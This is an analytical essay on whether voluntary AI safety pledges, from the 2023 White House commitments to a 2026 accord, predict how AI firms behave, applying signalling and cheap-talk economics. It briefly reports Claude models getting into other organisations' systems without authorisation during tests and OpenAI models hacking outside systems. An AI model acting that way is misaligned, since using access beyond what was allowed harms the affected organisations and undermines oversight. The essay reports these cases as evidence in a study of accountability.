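# Do early voluntary pledges predict how AI firms later behave on safety?

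## What AI firms pledged, and what it would mean for a pledge to predict behaviour

A voluntary AI safety pledge is a firm's public promise, usually made to a government, to test, secure or report on its AI systems, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Governments began collecting these pledges in 2023, when hardly any laws dealt with the most capable AI models. Firms signed pledges at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, in Brussels that September, and at the White House again in September 2026. Nearly all the well-known American AI developers have signed at least two of the four.

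A signed pledge is one of the few early signs of a firm's attitude to safety that outsiders can see. It is much less clear whether the pledge predicts what the firm does later, and that depends partly on why firms sign. They may already be careful and want people to know it, they may sign because they give up nothing by signing, or they may hope that a promise now will prevent a law later. Each motive leads to a different expectation about later behaviour, and all of these expectations depend on exactly what the firms promised.

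### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened seven firms at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of them are frontier developers, meaning firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Going by the administration's fact sheet, which survives in a policy archive as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the seven promised to:

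1. test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks (people in the trade call this red-teaming);
2. share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other firms, governments and researchers;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against thieves and insiders;
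4. make it easy for outsiders to find and report faults;
5. develop watermarks or similar means of telling users that AI made a piece of content;
6. report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems, from cancer prevention to climate change.

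The eight pledges differ a good deal in difficulty. Guarding model weights costs money and hinders researchers, while the eighth pledge is close to what most AI firms already advertised as their purpose. Firms mostly meet the sixth through system cards (some call them model cards), the safety reports they publish with new models.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. On a strict reading, a signatory could release a model no more powerful than GPT-4 without testing it and still keep its pledge.

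Eight more firms signed on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. For this round, officials changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model, presumably because several of the new signatories were never going to build models beyond the industry frontier. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) records Apple as the sixteenth signatory, in July 2024. By then Apple had launched its own AI product, Apple Intelligence.

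The order of the three waves is not a reliable ranking of firms' eagerness, because a firm's date depends partly on when the White House called it in. The waves also contain different kinds of business. Of the first seven firms, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined it in May 2024. The second wave includes a chip designer and several software companies, some of which, as Wang and colleagues note, largely do not develop models. Any difference between early and late signatories could therefore partly reflect the kind of company.

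Firms faced no formal penalty for breaking the commitments, and nobody had the job of checking whether they kept them. In the July fact sheet, the administration promised only to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". Firms said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force, and in September officials described the commitments as a bridge to government action. An executive order on AI followed that autumn. President Trump later rescinded it, but nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments.

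### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen firms joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists American companies and many from elsewhere, including Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu in China.

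Unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul pledge set a deliverable and a deadline. Each firm that had not already published a safety framework was to do so before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a firm's published policy on how it will measure and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, first proposed such frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic adopted the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September.

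AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out what the framework must contain. The firm sets thresholds, the levels of severe risk it would regard as intolerable, and explains how it chose them. It describes the safeguards that will keep a model below those levels. It then commits to continue developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. If no safeguard would be enough, the firm promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This pause commitment is the most demanding promise in any of the four pledges, since keeping it could mean abandoning a product while competitors ship theirs.

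The same text leaves firms a lot of discretion, though. They write their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments "as appropriate". They may change their approach if they explain the change publicly, and may withhold commercially sensitive details if disclosure would do more harm than good. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a firm that trails the frontier can argue that it has nothing to report. No regulator checks compliance and breaches carry no penalty, though a firm that ignored the Paris deadline risked some embarrassment.

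Signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices that repeats the eight White House commitments, from red-teaming to helping address the world's greatest challenges. Companies such as Google and OpenAI had already made these promises in 2023, but the promises were new for companies such as xAI and Mistral, which had not signed then.

On 7 February 2025, the British government added four firms to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024). MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. The deadline they signed up to was the Paris summit, which began three days after the update.

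### The EU AI Pact and the 2026 accord

The EU AI Pact is a different sort of pledge because it invites companies to start complying early with a law. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages over several years. More than a hundred companies signed the Pact at its launch on 25 September 2024. The European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) lists the three core actions they committed to: adopting an AI governance strategy, identifying which of their systems the Act is likely to class as high-risk (such as hiring systems), and promoting AI literacy among staff. More than half made extra pledges, such as human oversight or the labelling of deepfakes.

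These pledges have little to do with catastrophic risk. The governance strategy is partly meant to "foster the uptake of AI" inside the company, which is a business aim as much as a safety one. The European Commission's running list, now more than 230 names long, includes Porsche, Vodafone and the IKEA Group, which use AI far more than they build it. The pledges are not legally binding. A company that neglects them loses nothing at first, but it can be penalised under the Act if it fails to meet the requirements once they apply.

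On 29 September 2026 six firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it created no new regulatory requirement.

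Here is who signed what. An asterisk marks a late addition to a list that others had opened.

| Firm | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU AI Pact | White House accord 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI | July 2023 | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Meta | July 2023 | May 2024 | No | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | July 2023 | May 2024 | Yes | No |
| Inflection | July 2023 | May 2024 | No | No |
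| Cohere, IBM | September 2023 | May 2024 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | February 2025* | No | Yes |
| Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce | September 2023 | No | Yes | No |
| Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | No | No | No |
| Apple | July 2024* | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | May 2024 | No | Yes |
| Samsung | No | May 2024 | Yes | No |
| Mistral, Naver, G42, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | No | May 2024 | No | No |
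| Magic, MiniMax, 01.ai | No | February 2025* | No | No |

Only Google and OpenAI appear in all four columns. Anthropic, whose executives talk about AI risk more than most, is missing from the EU AI Pact, and so is Mistral, a French company. The Commission warns that new names can take a while to appear, so an absence is slightly less certain than a presence. The Pact concerns the ordinary business use of AI, and a firm might stay out for reasons unrelated to how it handles dangerous models. Porsche's signature therefore doesn't show that it cares more about safety than Anthropic or Mistral, and any comparison of signatories with other firms has to specify which pledge they signed.

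### Association, delivery and cause

The claim that pledges predict behaviour can mean three things, which people often confuse. It can mean that signatories behave better than other firms, whatever the reason (association). It can mean that a firm did the specific thing it promised (delivery). Or it can mean that the pledge made the firm act differently than it would have if nobody had asked it to sign (cause).

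A pledge can be kept, and can predict how firms behave, without changing what any firm does. Suppose four of ten AI firms sell to banks, and already use outside experts to attack their models before release because the banks insist on it. The other six don't use outside testers. A government invites all ten to sign a promise to use them, and only the four sign, because they don't have to change anything. A year later, all four signatories use outside testers and no other firm does. Signing is perfectly associated with outside testing, and every signatory kept its promise, but the pledge had no effect because the four would have continued testing to satisfy the banks.

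Statisticians call this a selection effect because the signatories already differed from the other firms before the pledge. The list of signatories still helps someone guess which firms test their models, but only as long as the same sort of firm keeps signing. Suppose the government pressures the other six firms into signing. Unless signing changes how they work, six of the ten signatories will then do no outside testing, and a guess based on the list will be wrong for all six.

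Something close to the invented case happened in Seoul. The British government asked firms to publish safety frameworks "where they have not done so already", and OpenAI's representative noted in the same announcement that OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before. Anthropic already had its policy too, so both firms had published a framework before they signed the promise to do so. The commitment cannot explain why their frameworks existed, though it may have affected the firms afterwards, for example by making the frameworks more awkward to drop.

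The reverse can happen too. A pledge might push a careless firm into its first serious testing but bring it up only to the level of firms that never signed. Signatories would then look no better than other firms even though the pledge had worked, so finding no difference between the two groups would not prove that a pledge had no effect.

Which of the three matters depends on who is asking. An investor or a job applicant choosing between firms needs to know whether pledges are associated with later behaviour. An official deciding whether to collect more signatures or draft a law needs to know whether pledges cause that behaviour, and will go badly wrong by inferring cause from association. Delivery matters to anyone deciding whether to believe a firm's next promise, though a firm can keep an easy promise and still behave badly on everything the promise didn't cover.

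Even association, which should be the easiest of these to establish, is hard to show for AI firms because there are few firms to compare the signatories with. Almost every leading American developer signed at least one pledge. Some notable developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, signed none of the four, but they also differ from the signatories in nationality, size and legal environment. Researchers have therefore mostly had to compare early signatories with late ones. Wang and colleagues did this for the White House commitments and found that the July 2023 group scored higher, but this doesn't show whether signing early had anything to do with it.

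### What firms choose to publish

All three questions are hard to answer in practice because most of the evidence about what firms do comes from the firms. Wang and colleagues, who made the most thorough check of the White House commitments, used only material that companies had released up to the end of 2024. If they found no public document showing that a firm had done something, they scored that item zero. This rule is reasonable, and they defend it partly as fair, since each firm controls what it publishes. But a zero can mean either that the firm did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it.

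Only the sixth of the eight commitments required firms to tell the public anything, so keeping quiet about the others did not breach the pledge. Firms also sometimes have good reason to keep quiet. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help anyone trying to steal them, and a firm that passes information to a government in confidence may not be free to say so.

A company's published claims can also overstate how well it kept its pledges. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting faults, as evidence that it had kept the fourth commitment. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this because the company had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta counted its public releases about its models as information sharing, but the researchers counted only exchanges that go beyond public disclosure. Both companies could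 honestly believe they had kept their commitments, because the White House wording is loose and never specifies what would count as doing so.

Any link between early signing and good conduct, as judged from what firms publish, may partly reflect how much they publish. Large firms with policy staff and research groups publish more of everything, and they were also the first to be invited to sign.

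Honest reporting can even count against a firm. By September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during tests. A firm that had the same accidents and reported none would have a cleaner public record, even though the pledges were meant to encourage openness about risk. Leaks and press investigations correct for this a little. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But a firm with more unhappy employees, or more reporters following it, will tend to look worse than another firm that behaves the same way.

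Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after signing on what they did under each commitment, so that outsiders can judge whether anything changed. The 2023 commitments did not require this. The EU AI Pact came somewhat closer, since the Commission invited but did not require signatories to report publicly on their progress after twelve months.

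## The view that signing reveals which firms are careful

Managers at an AI firm know how seriously it takes safety, but outsiders mostly don't. A careful firm can't prove much by saying that it is careful, since a careless firm can publish the same sentences. On the signalling view, a public pledge can solve this problem. Signalling means showing a hidden quality by doing something that would be too burdensome for those who lack it. A careful firm can promise the president that it will test its models because it was going to test them anyway. A careless firm that makes the same promise has to change how it works or risk exposure. If that risk is large enough, the careless firm won't sign, and the signatories will be roughly the careful firms.

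If signing a pledge revealed which firms are careful, both developers and their competitors would benefit. Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that developers want the public to trust them, and that their competitors want to know whether others are taking precautions, so they can avoid cutting corners to keep up. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats safety as a collective action problem, in which many companies would prefer to build AI more carefully but competition pushes each to invest less in care than it otherwise would. If firms could believe each other's promises, more of them could be careful without falling behind.

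Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that for the White House commitments "the credibility part has not yet been achieved", as public distrust of AI showed. So the strongest version of the view is that a signature is evidence of care if careless firms have good reason not to sign. Economists worked out what that requires long before anyone asked AI firms for pledges.

### Spence's job-market model

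*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) asks what an employer can learn from job applicants' education when it can't see in advance how productive they will be. In Spence's numerical example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A level y of education costs the more productive workers y/2 in money and effort, and costs the others y. Education does not make anyone better at the job.

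Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without studying. A less productive worker who studies ends up with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they don't study. Since only the productive workers study, the employer finds that educated workers are worth 2, and nobody has a reason to change. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units gives the same result. Economists call this separating, because the two types of worker behave differently and so reveal their type.

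Education works as a signal only because it costs the two types different amounts. If it cost them the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, which economists call pooling. Pooling can happen even when the costs differ, if the requirement is too low. Say the two types are equally common, and the employer pays the average value of 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone with less. After the cost of studying, the less productive worker gets 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 and the more productive worker gets 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Both amounts are more than the 1 they would get without studying, so everyone studies and the employer can't tell the two types apart.

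Spence adds that a signal works only if it is available in a suitable amount. If workers could buy education only in blocks of one or three units, one unit wouldn't set the productive workers apart and three wouldn't be worth it to them. Pledges have a similar problem, because a government usually writes one text for every firm and a careful firm can't sign a more demanding version. It can still do something more demanding on its own, as Anthropic did when it adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy eight months before the Seoul summit.

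### Costly signals from AI firms

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied this way of thinking to AI. It calls a statement or action a costly signal if the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price for backing down, and it describes four ways of creating that cost:

- **Tying hands:** making a commitment in public, such as a promise to test AI models.
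- **Sunk costs:** paying at the start, for instance by building testing facilities.
- **Instalment costs:** taking on a cost that falls due later, such as continuing verification of AI systems.
- **Reducible costs:** paying up front for something that may earn the money back, such as research into models that people can interpret more easily.

Most of what firms promised in 2023 and 2024 is an example of tying hands. Signing requires almost nothing of a firm on the day, and a careless firm will decline only if it expects to be penalized later for breaking the promise. The brief also discusses a firm that took a loss up front. Anthropic gave up possible revenue by holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Observers could see the delay, whereas they have to take a promise about future testing largely on trust.

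Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that a written commitment to behave ethically cannot work as a signal on its own, because what matters is whether the firms that make such commitments behave differently. Rosenstock compares two signals from biology. Some gazelles jump high when they see a predator, which shows that they would be hard to catch, and a slow gazelle can't fake the jump. Poisonous frogs have bright colours that warn predators, but some harmless frogs have the same colours. A signed pledge looks more like the frog's colouring. Even a sincere pledge can mislead, since the people who write a company's principles may mean them while commercial incentives push the company to act differently.

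### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows when a pledge separates careful firms from careless ones. Suppose signing earns a firm trust worth B = 10. Keeping the pledge costs a careless firm 15 but a careful firm only 4, because the careful firm already has most of the staff and habits it needs. If a firm breaks the pledge, outsiders catch it with probability q, and it then loses L = 20 in customers, staff and political goodwill. A firm of either type that signs and breaks the pledge therefore gets 10 − 20q on average.

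| Choice | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Don't sign | 0 | 0 |
| Sign and keep the pledge | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Sign and break it, q = 0.3 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Sign and break it, q = 0.6 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 12 = −2 |

At q = 0.3, the careful firm signs and keeps its promise, since 6 is better than 4. The careless firm signs and breaks its promise, since 4 is better than the 0 it gets by not signing. Because both sign, an outsider can't use the list to tell them apart. At q = 0.6, the careless firm loses whether it keeps the pledge or breaks it, so only the careful firm signs, and an outsider can tell which firm is careful.

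The pledge has the same wording in both cases and is equally easy to sign, but the chance of detection differs. Doubling the penalty to 40 while leaving q at 0.3 would have had the same effect, because the careless firm signs whenever B is larger than q × L. Signatures become informative when the expected penalty, q × L, exceeds the reward for signing, B.

If q falls below 0.2, the careful firm breaks its promise too, because the expected penalty is less than the 4 it would save. Making the pledge more prestigious can also ruin it as a signal. If B rises to 16, the careless firm gains by signing and breaking its promise even at q = 0.6 (16 − 12 = 4). At q = 0.9 it would sign and keep its promise, because keeping it yields 16 − 15 = 1 and breaking it yields 16 − 18 = −2. The list would again contain both types, but this time the pledge would make the careless firm behave well. That would suit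 a government that wants better conduct, although an investor could not use the list to pick out the careful firms.

The example simplifies by holding B fixed, whereas in Spence's model employers learn from experience and adjust what they pay. If outsiders noticed that many signatories were breaking their word, a signature would be worth less, and some careless firms would stop bothering to sign. The example also leaves out reasons other than care that a pledge might be easier to keep. Google can protect model weights more cheaply than a start-up because it already runs a huge security operation, so a demanding pledge might partly separate rich firms from poor ones.

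### Who would catch a broken pledge, and what it would cost

We don't know q for real pledges, but it has probably been low for the White House commitments because nobody has been checking them, and a firm can lower it further by publishing less. This is a problem for the signalling view, because careless firms gain the most from secrecy. If q were 0.6 for open firms and 0.3 for secretive ones, a careless firm could sign, publish little, and come out ahead by 4.

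Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that in such a market responsible developers pay more for safety, while "less cautious actors can make similar claims at lower expense". They propose that outside auditors with access to confidential information check whether firms do what they say. They define four levels of audit and place the best current practice in AI at the lowest. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but that is not yet feasible. The outside auditors in the 2026 White House accord should therefore raise q, though by how much depends on what the firms let them see. Brundage's 2024 essay suggests paying whistleblowers who expose false safety claims, as the American financial regulator does for fraud, which could help uncover what a company hides from its auditors.

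The penalty matters as much as the chance of detection. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on expert services such as legal advice, argues that polished documents stop being a sign of competence once AI lets any provider produce them easily. A promise to pay if the job goes wrong, such as a warranty, is still a sign of competence because a bad provider expects to pay out more often. The same reasoning probably applies to safety frameworks, which a careless firm can now draft in an afternoon. But a promise to pay is worth only as much as the firm could pay, which is a serious limit when the harm is a catastrophe. None of the four pledges included such a promise, although California law now allows fines for large developers that break their own frameworks.

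Without fines, L is mostly reputation. Spence's job seekers appear in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, but a few prominent AI firms sign one pledge after another, so a firm caught breaking one should find that people trust its next one less. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, applies this reasoning to Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that a track record of treating commitments as damaging to break "was very good for safety outcomes and policy adoption", and that Anthropic gave up something valuable when it loosened its policy in 2026.

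### Why signing first might mean more

Supporters of the signalling view can add that early signatures are better evidence than late ones, because an early signatory commits before it knows whether its competitors will follow, and may have to pay for testing and security while they don't.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a cost that falls only on firms that keep their word can't deter firms that plan to break it. In the worked example, suppose that signing early adds 3 to the cost of keeping the pledge. The careless firm at q = 0.3 is unaffected, because it never intended to keep the pledge and still gains 4 by breaking it. The careful firm's gain from keeping the pledge falls from 6 to 3, so it now does better by breaking it too.

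Scrutiny is different, because it falls on the firms that break their word. The first seven firms made their promises in July 2023 at a White House event devoted to them, while Apple's signature a year later was one item in a longer announcement. If the attention meant that the first group faced a higher q, careless firms had more reason to stay out of it. Uncertainty could have a similar effect. Nobody knew in July 2023 how closely the government or the press would check, so a careless firm might have waited, seen that nobody was checking very hard, and signed later. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) found that utilities that joined an American climate programme early had invested more in environmental improvements than late joiners. Something like this might explain the difference.

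Those early utilities were also more visible and under more political pressure, which suggests another explanation. Spence distinguishes signals, which people can choose to acquire, from indices, which are observable traits they can't change, such as age. A firm's fame in July 2023 was closer to an index. The White House called in the well-known model developers first, so an outsider may learn from an early date mainly that the firm was already prominent. The date works as a signal only if a careless firm could have signed in July and chose not to.

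### What should happen if the view is right

Three predictions follow, and each could turn out to be false.

1. Early signatories should behave better than late signatories and firms that never signed. The gap should remain when the comparison is between firms of similar size and type, and it should extend to safety matters that the pledge didn't mention, since care is supposed to be a trait of the whole firm.

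2. Firms should keep specific promises, and keep them more reliably than vague ones. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that developers can show responsible behaviour more easily when they make precise claims that evidence can support or refute. A promise to publish a document by a set date has a high q, because anyone can look for the document. A promise to give priority to research on societal risks has a q close to zero, because almost any research would seem to satisfy it. Careless firms should also be reluctant to sign the specific promises in the first place.

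3. Pledges should survive commercial pressure, at least up to a point. Once a firm has signed, it does better by keeping its promise as long as keeping it costs less than q × L. At q = 0.6 that limit is 12, three times what the careful firm expected to pay, but at q = 0.3 it is only 6.

The limit in the third prediction means that a broken promise doesn't prove the firm was careless when it signed. Keeping the promise can become harder for reasons outside its control, especially if competitors don't make the same sacrifice. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic gave roughly this reason for revising its pause commitment, arguing that some promises make sense only if other companies match them. This reason could be sincere or a careless firm's excuse, so it helps to look at what the firm did while the promise was still in force, and whether it announced the change before it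 needed the extra freedom.

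## The view that pledges are cheap talk

In the signalling example, a careless firm signs a pledge and breaks it whenever the expected penalty is smaller than the reward for signing. People who regard pledges as cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make and bind nobody, think the expected penalty is close to zero. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) adds to this definition that nobody can verify the statements.

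The White House commitments fit the description of cheap talk well, since they carry no penalties and nobody checks whether firms keep them. Careful and careless firms could both sign, get a day of good publicity, and go on behaving as before. If that is what happened, outsiders learn from the list of signatories only that these firms wanted to look responsible, which they already knew. On this view, a firm that later kept a promise did so because it was good for business, and would have done the same without signing.

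### When people can believe costless talk

Cheap talk is sometimes informative. Farrell and Rabin imagine a company hiring Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The company wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an easier one if it is low. If Sally would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the company can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and the company can't easily monitor her performance, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, so the company learns nothing by asking.

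AI firms are probably somewhere between these cases. They would like governments and customers to think them more careful than they are, but perhaps only up to a point, since a firm that persuades a government it has superb security may then have to live up to that. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a speaker in this position can credibly reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The listener can generally learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

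### Carefulness on a scale from 0 to 1

A 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through the standard example of an adviser and a decision maker, and the same numbers work for an AI firm. Suppose the firm's true carefulness, t, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the firm knows t. Outsiders want to estimate t accurately, while the firm wants their estimate to be t + b, slightly above the true value. Outsiders know that b is 0.1.

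Exact claims can't be credible. If outsiders took them at face value, a firm at 0.5 would claim 0.6. If outsiders then subtracted 0.1 from every claim, the firm would claim 0.7, and it could offset any larger discount in the same way.

Rougher claims can work. Suppose outsiders recognise only two statements, "low" and "high", with a dividing line at c. When a firm says "low", their best estimate is the middle of the lower range, c/2. When it says "high", their best estimate is (1 + c)/2. A firm exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two statements, because otherwise firms just to one side of it would switch. That firm wants an estimate of c + b, so c + b has to be halfway between the two estimates:

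c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 1/4

This gives c = 1/2 − 2b, which is 0.3 when b is 0.1. Outsiders then estimate 0.15 for a firm that says "low" and 0.65 for one that says "high". A firm at 0.25 would like an estimate of 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the firm truthfully says "low", because saying "high" would exaggerate more than it wants. A line at 0.5 would fail, because the estimates would be 0.25 and 0.75, and a firm at 0.45 would want 0.55 and therefore say "high" despite being below the line.

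The firm can credibly send a finer message, such as "low", "medium" or "high", only if b is less than 1/12, or about 0.083. By the same reasoning as before, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. Three ranges would therefore have lengths d, d + 4b and d + 8b, which can add up to 1 only if b is below that threshold. At b = 0.1, outsiders can learn at most whether the firm is below or above 0.3.

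| How much better the firm wants to look (b) | Most that outsiders can learn | Their estimates of t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 |
| 0.1 | below or above 0.3 | 0.15 or 0.65 |
| 0.2 | below or above 0.1 | 0.05 or 0.55 |
| 0.25 or more | nothing | 0.5 |

At b = 0.2, nine in ten firms make the same claim, and hearing it raises outsiders' estimate only from 0.5 to 0.55. At b = 0.25, the lower range disappears. Outsiders then ignore whatever the firm says, so the firm has no reason to prefer one claim over another. Economists call this babbling. It can happen at any value of b, even though both sides do better on average when claims carry some information.

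### Vague wording

If outsiders can only learn that a firm is somewhere in a wide range, the firm gains little from a precise promise, so we should expect pledges to use words that cover a wide range of conduct. The model doesn't strictly imply this, because it describes how much a statement reveals and leaves the phrasing open. A firm could announce a carefulness of 0.83 and outsiders could take it to mean "above 0.3". But vague promises also appeal to firms because it is hard to prove they were broken.

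*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House's official text of the July 2023 commitments, contains a lot of vague wording. Companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", "advancing privacy" and "protecting children". The text doesn't specify how much power or money a team should get. Companies also promise to "work toward" sharing information, which is easier than sharing it, and to engage with civil society and academia "as appropriate".

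Wang and colleagues call the sentence about trust and safety teams the clearest example of vagueness in the commitments. When two of them separately scored the sixteen signatories on 30 items, they disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, partly because the wording was ambiguous. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They question whether such high-level commitments are meaningful.

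The Seoul text uses "as appropriate" four times, including in the promise to assess a model's risks before and during training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from SaferAI, a group that assesses AI firms' risk management, examined twelve companies' own safety frameworks. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. xAI's framework is precise about the harm the company wants to prevent, which includes an attack that causes more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It is much less precise about what xAI would do: the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

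Some firms' wording became vaguer over time. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and changed a promise to immediately notify law enforcement to "we may notify". Google DeepMind had named three internal councils to oversee its framework, but a later version referred to an "appropriate governance function" instead. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. On the cheap-talk view, this happens when a firm has more to gain from looking careful than from being careful, so its interests move further from its audience's and its statements carry less information.

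But careful firms have reasons to be vague too. Nobody knew in 2023 exactly how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and the White House text calls this "an open area of scientific inquiry". The same text also had to suit companies as different as Anthropic and Palantir. Stelling and colleagues add that flexible language may be reasonable while firms are still learning to manage these risks, and that a firm can loosen its public wording without changing what it does internally. Vague wording is therefore weak evidence that a firm is careless. The evidence is stronger when a firm replaces precise wording with vague wording and doesn't explain why, because it had already shown that it could be precise.

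Some of the wording is specific. In the White House text, companies promise to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it, to publish reports on major new models, and to offer rewards to outsiders who find faults. Someone who thinks pledges are cheap talk can explain each of these. Outsiders can't check the promise about weights because they can't see who has access. Firms already have a reason to publish reports, since they want to publicise what their new models can do. A company can meet the promise about rewards by including its AI systems in an existing bug bounty programme, which might cover only ordinary security flaws. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quotes the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman as saying that even a bounty excluding many problems with models "arguably complies". Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes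 that excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

These explanations are plausible, but if vague promises count as evidence of cheap talk and precise ones don't count against it, no pledge could refute the view. The fair test is a promise that is precise, is easy for outsiders to check, and requires a significant sacrifice to keep. The Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework was precise and easy to check, but writing a document requires fairly little sacrifice. Keeping the promise to stop developing a model that is too dangerous would require a very large sacrifice, but each firm decides for itself what counts as too dangerous.

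### Where firms and the public want the same thing

The best reply to the cheap-talk view comes from the same theory, in which talk carries information when the speaker's and listener's interests are close. How close they are may differ from one promise to another. Neither a firm nor the government wants thieves to steal the firm's model weights, which the White House text describes as "core intellectual property". A promise to guard them could therefore be fairly credible even without a penalty for breaking it. The firm's interests and the public's are much further apart when a test result would delay a profitable release, so a promise to pause in that situation conveys little.

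Firms also direct their pledges partly at each other, and a promise about future conduct can change what the listener does. Farrell and Rabin ask whether the speaker would make such a promise only if it were true, and whether the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. They illustrate this with two hunters who can hunt a stag together or catch rabbits separately. Each gets 9 if both hunt the stag and 7 if both catch rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8.

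A hunter who plans to catch rabbits still gains by persuading the other to go after the stag, getting 8 instead of 7. So the promise "I'll hunt the stag" doesn't prove that the speaker means it. But a hunter who expects to be believed does best by keeping the promise, getting 9 instead of 8. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that such a promise isn't credible and so achieves nothing. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that his argument is strong but suspect that talking would help the hunters a good deal.

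The rivalry between AI firms may instead resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by making less effort whatever the other does, and no promise can change that. Anthropic said it revised its pause commitment partly because some promises make sense only if other firms match them. If that accurately describes its incentives, the situation is closer to the stag hunt, and pledges might help firms trust each other. Pledges won't help if a firm would gain by cutting corners even when all its competitors were careful.

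### Holding a firm to a vague promise

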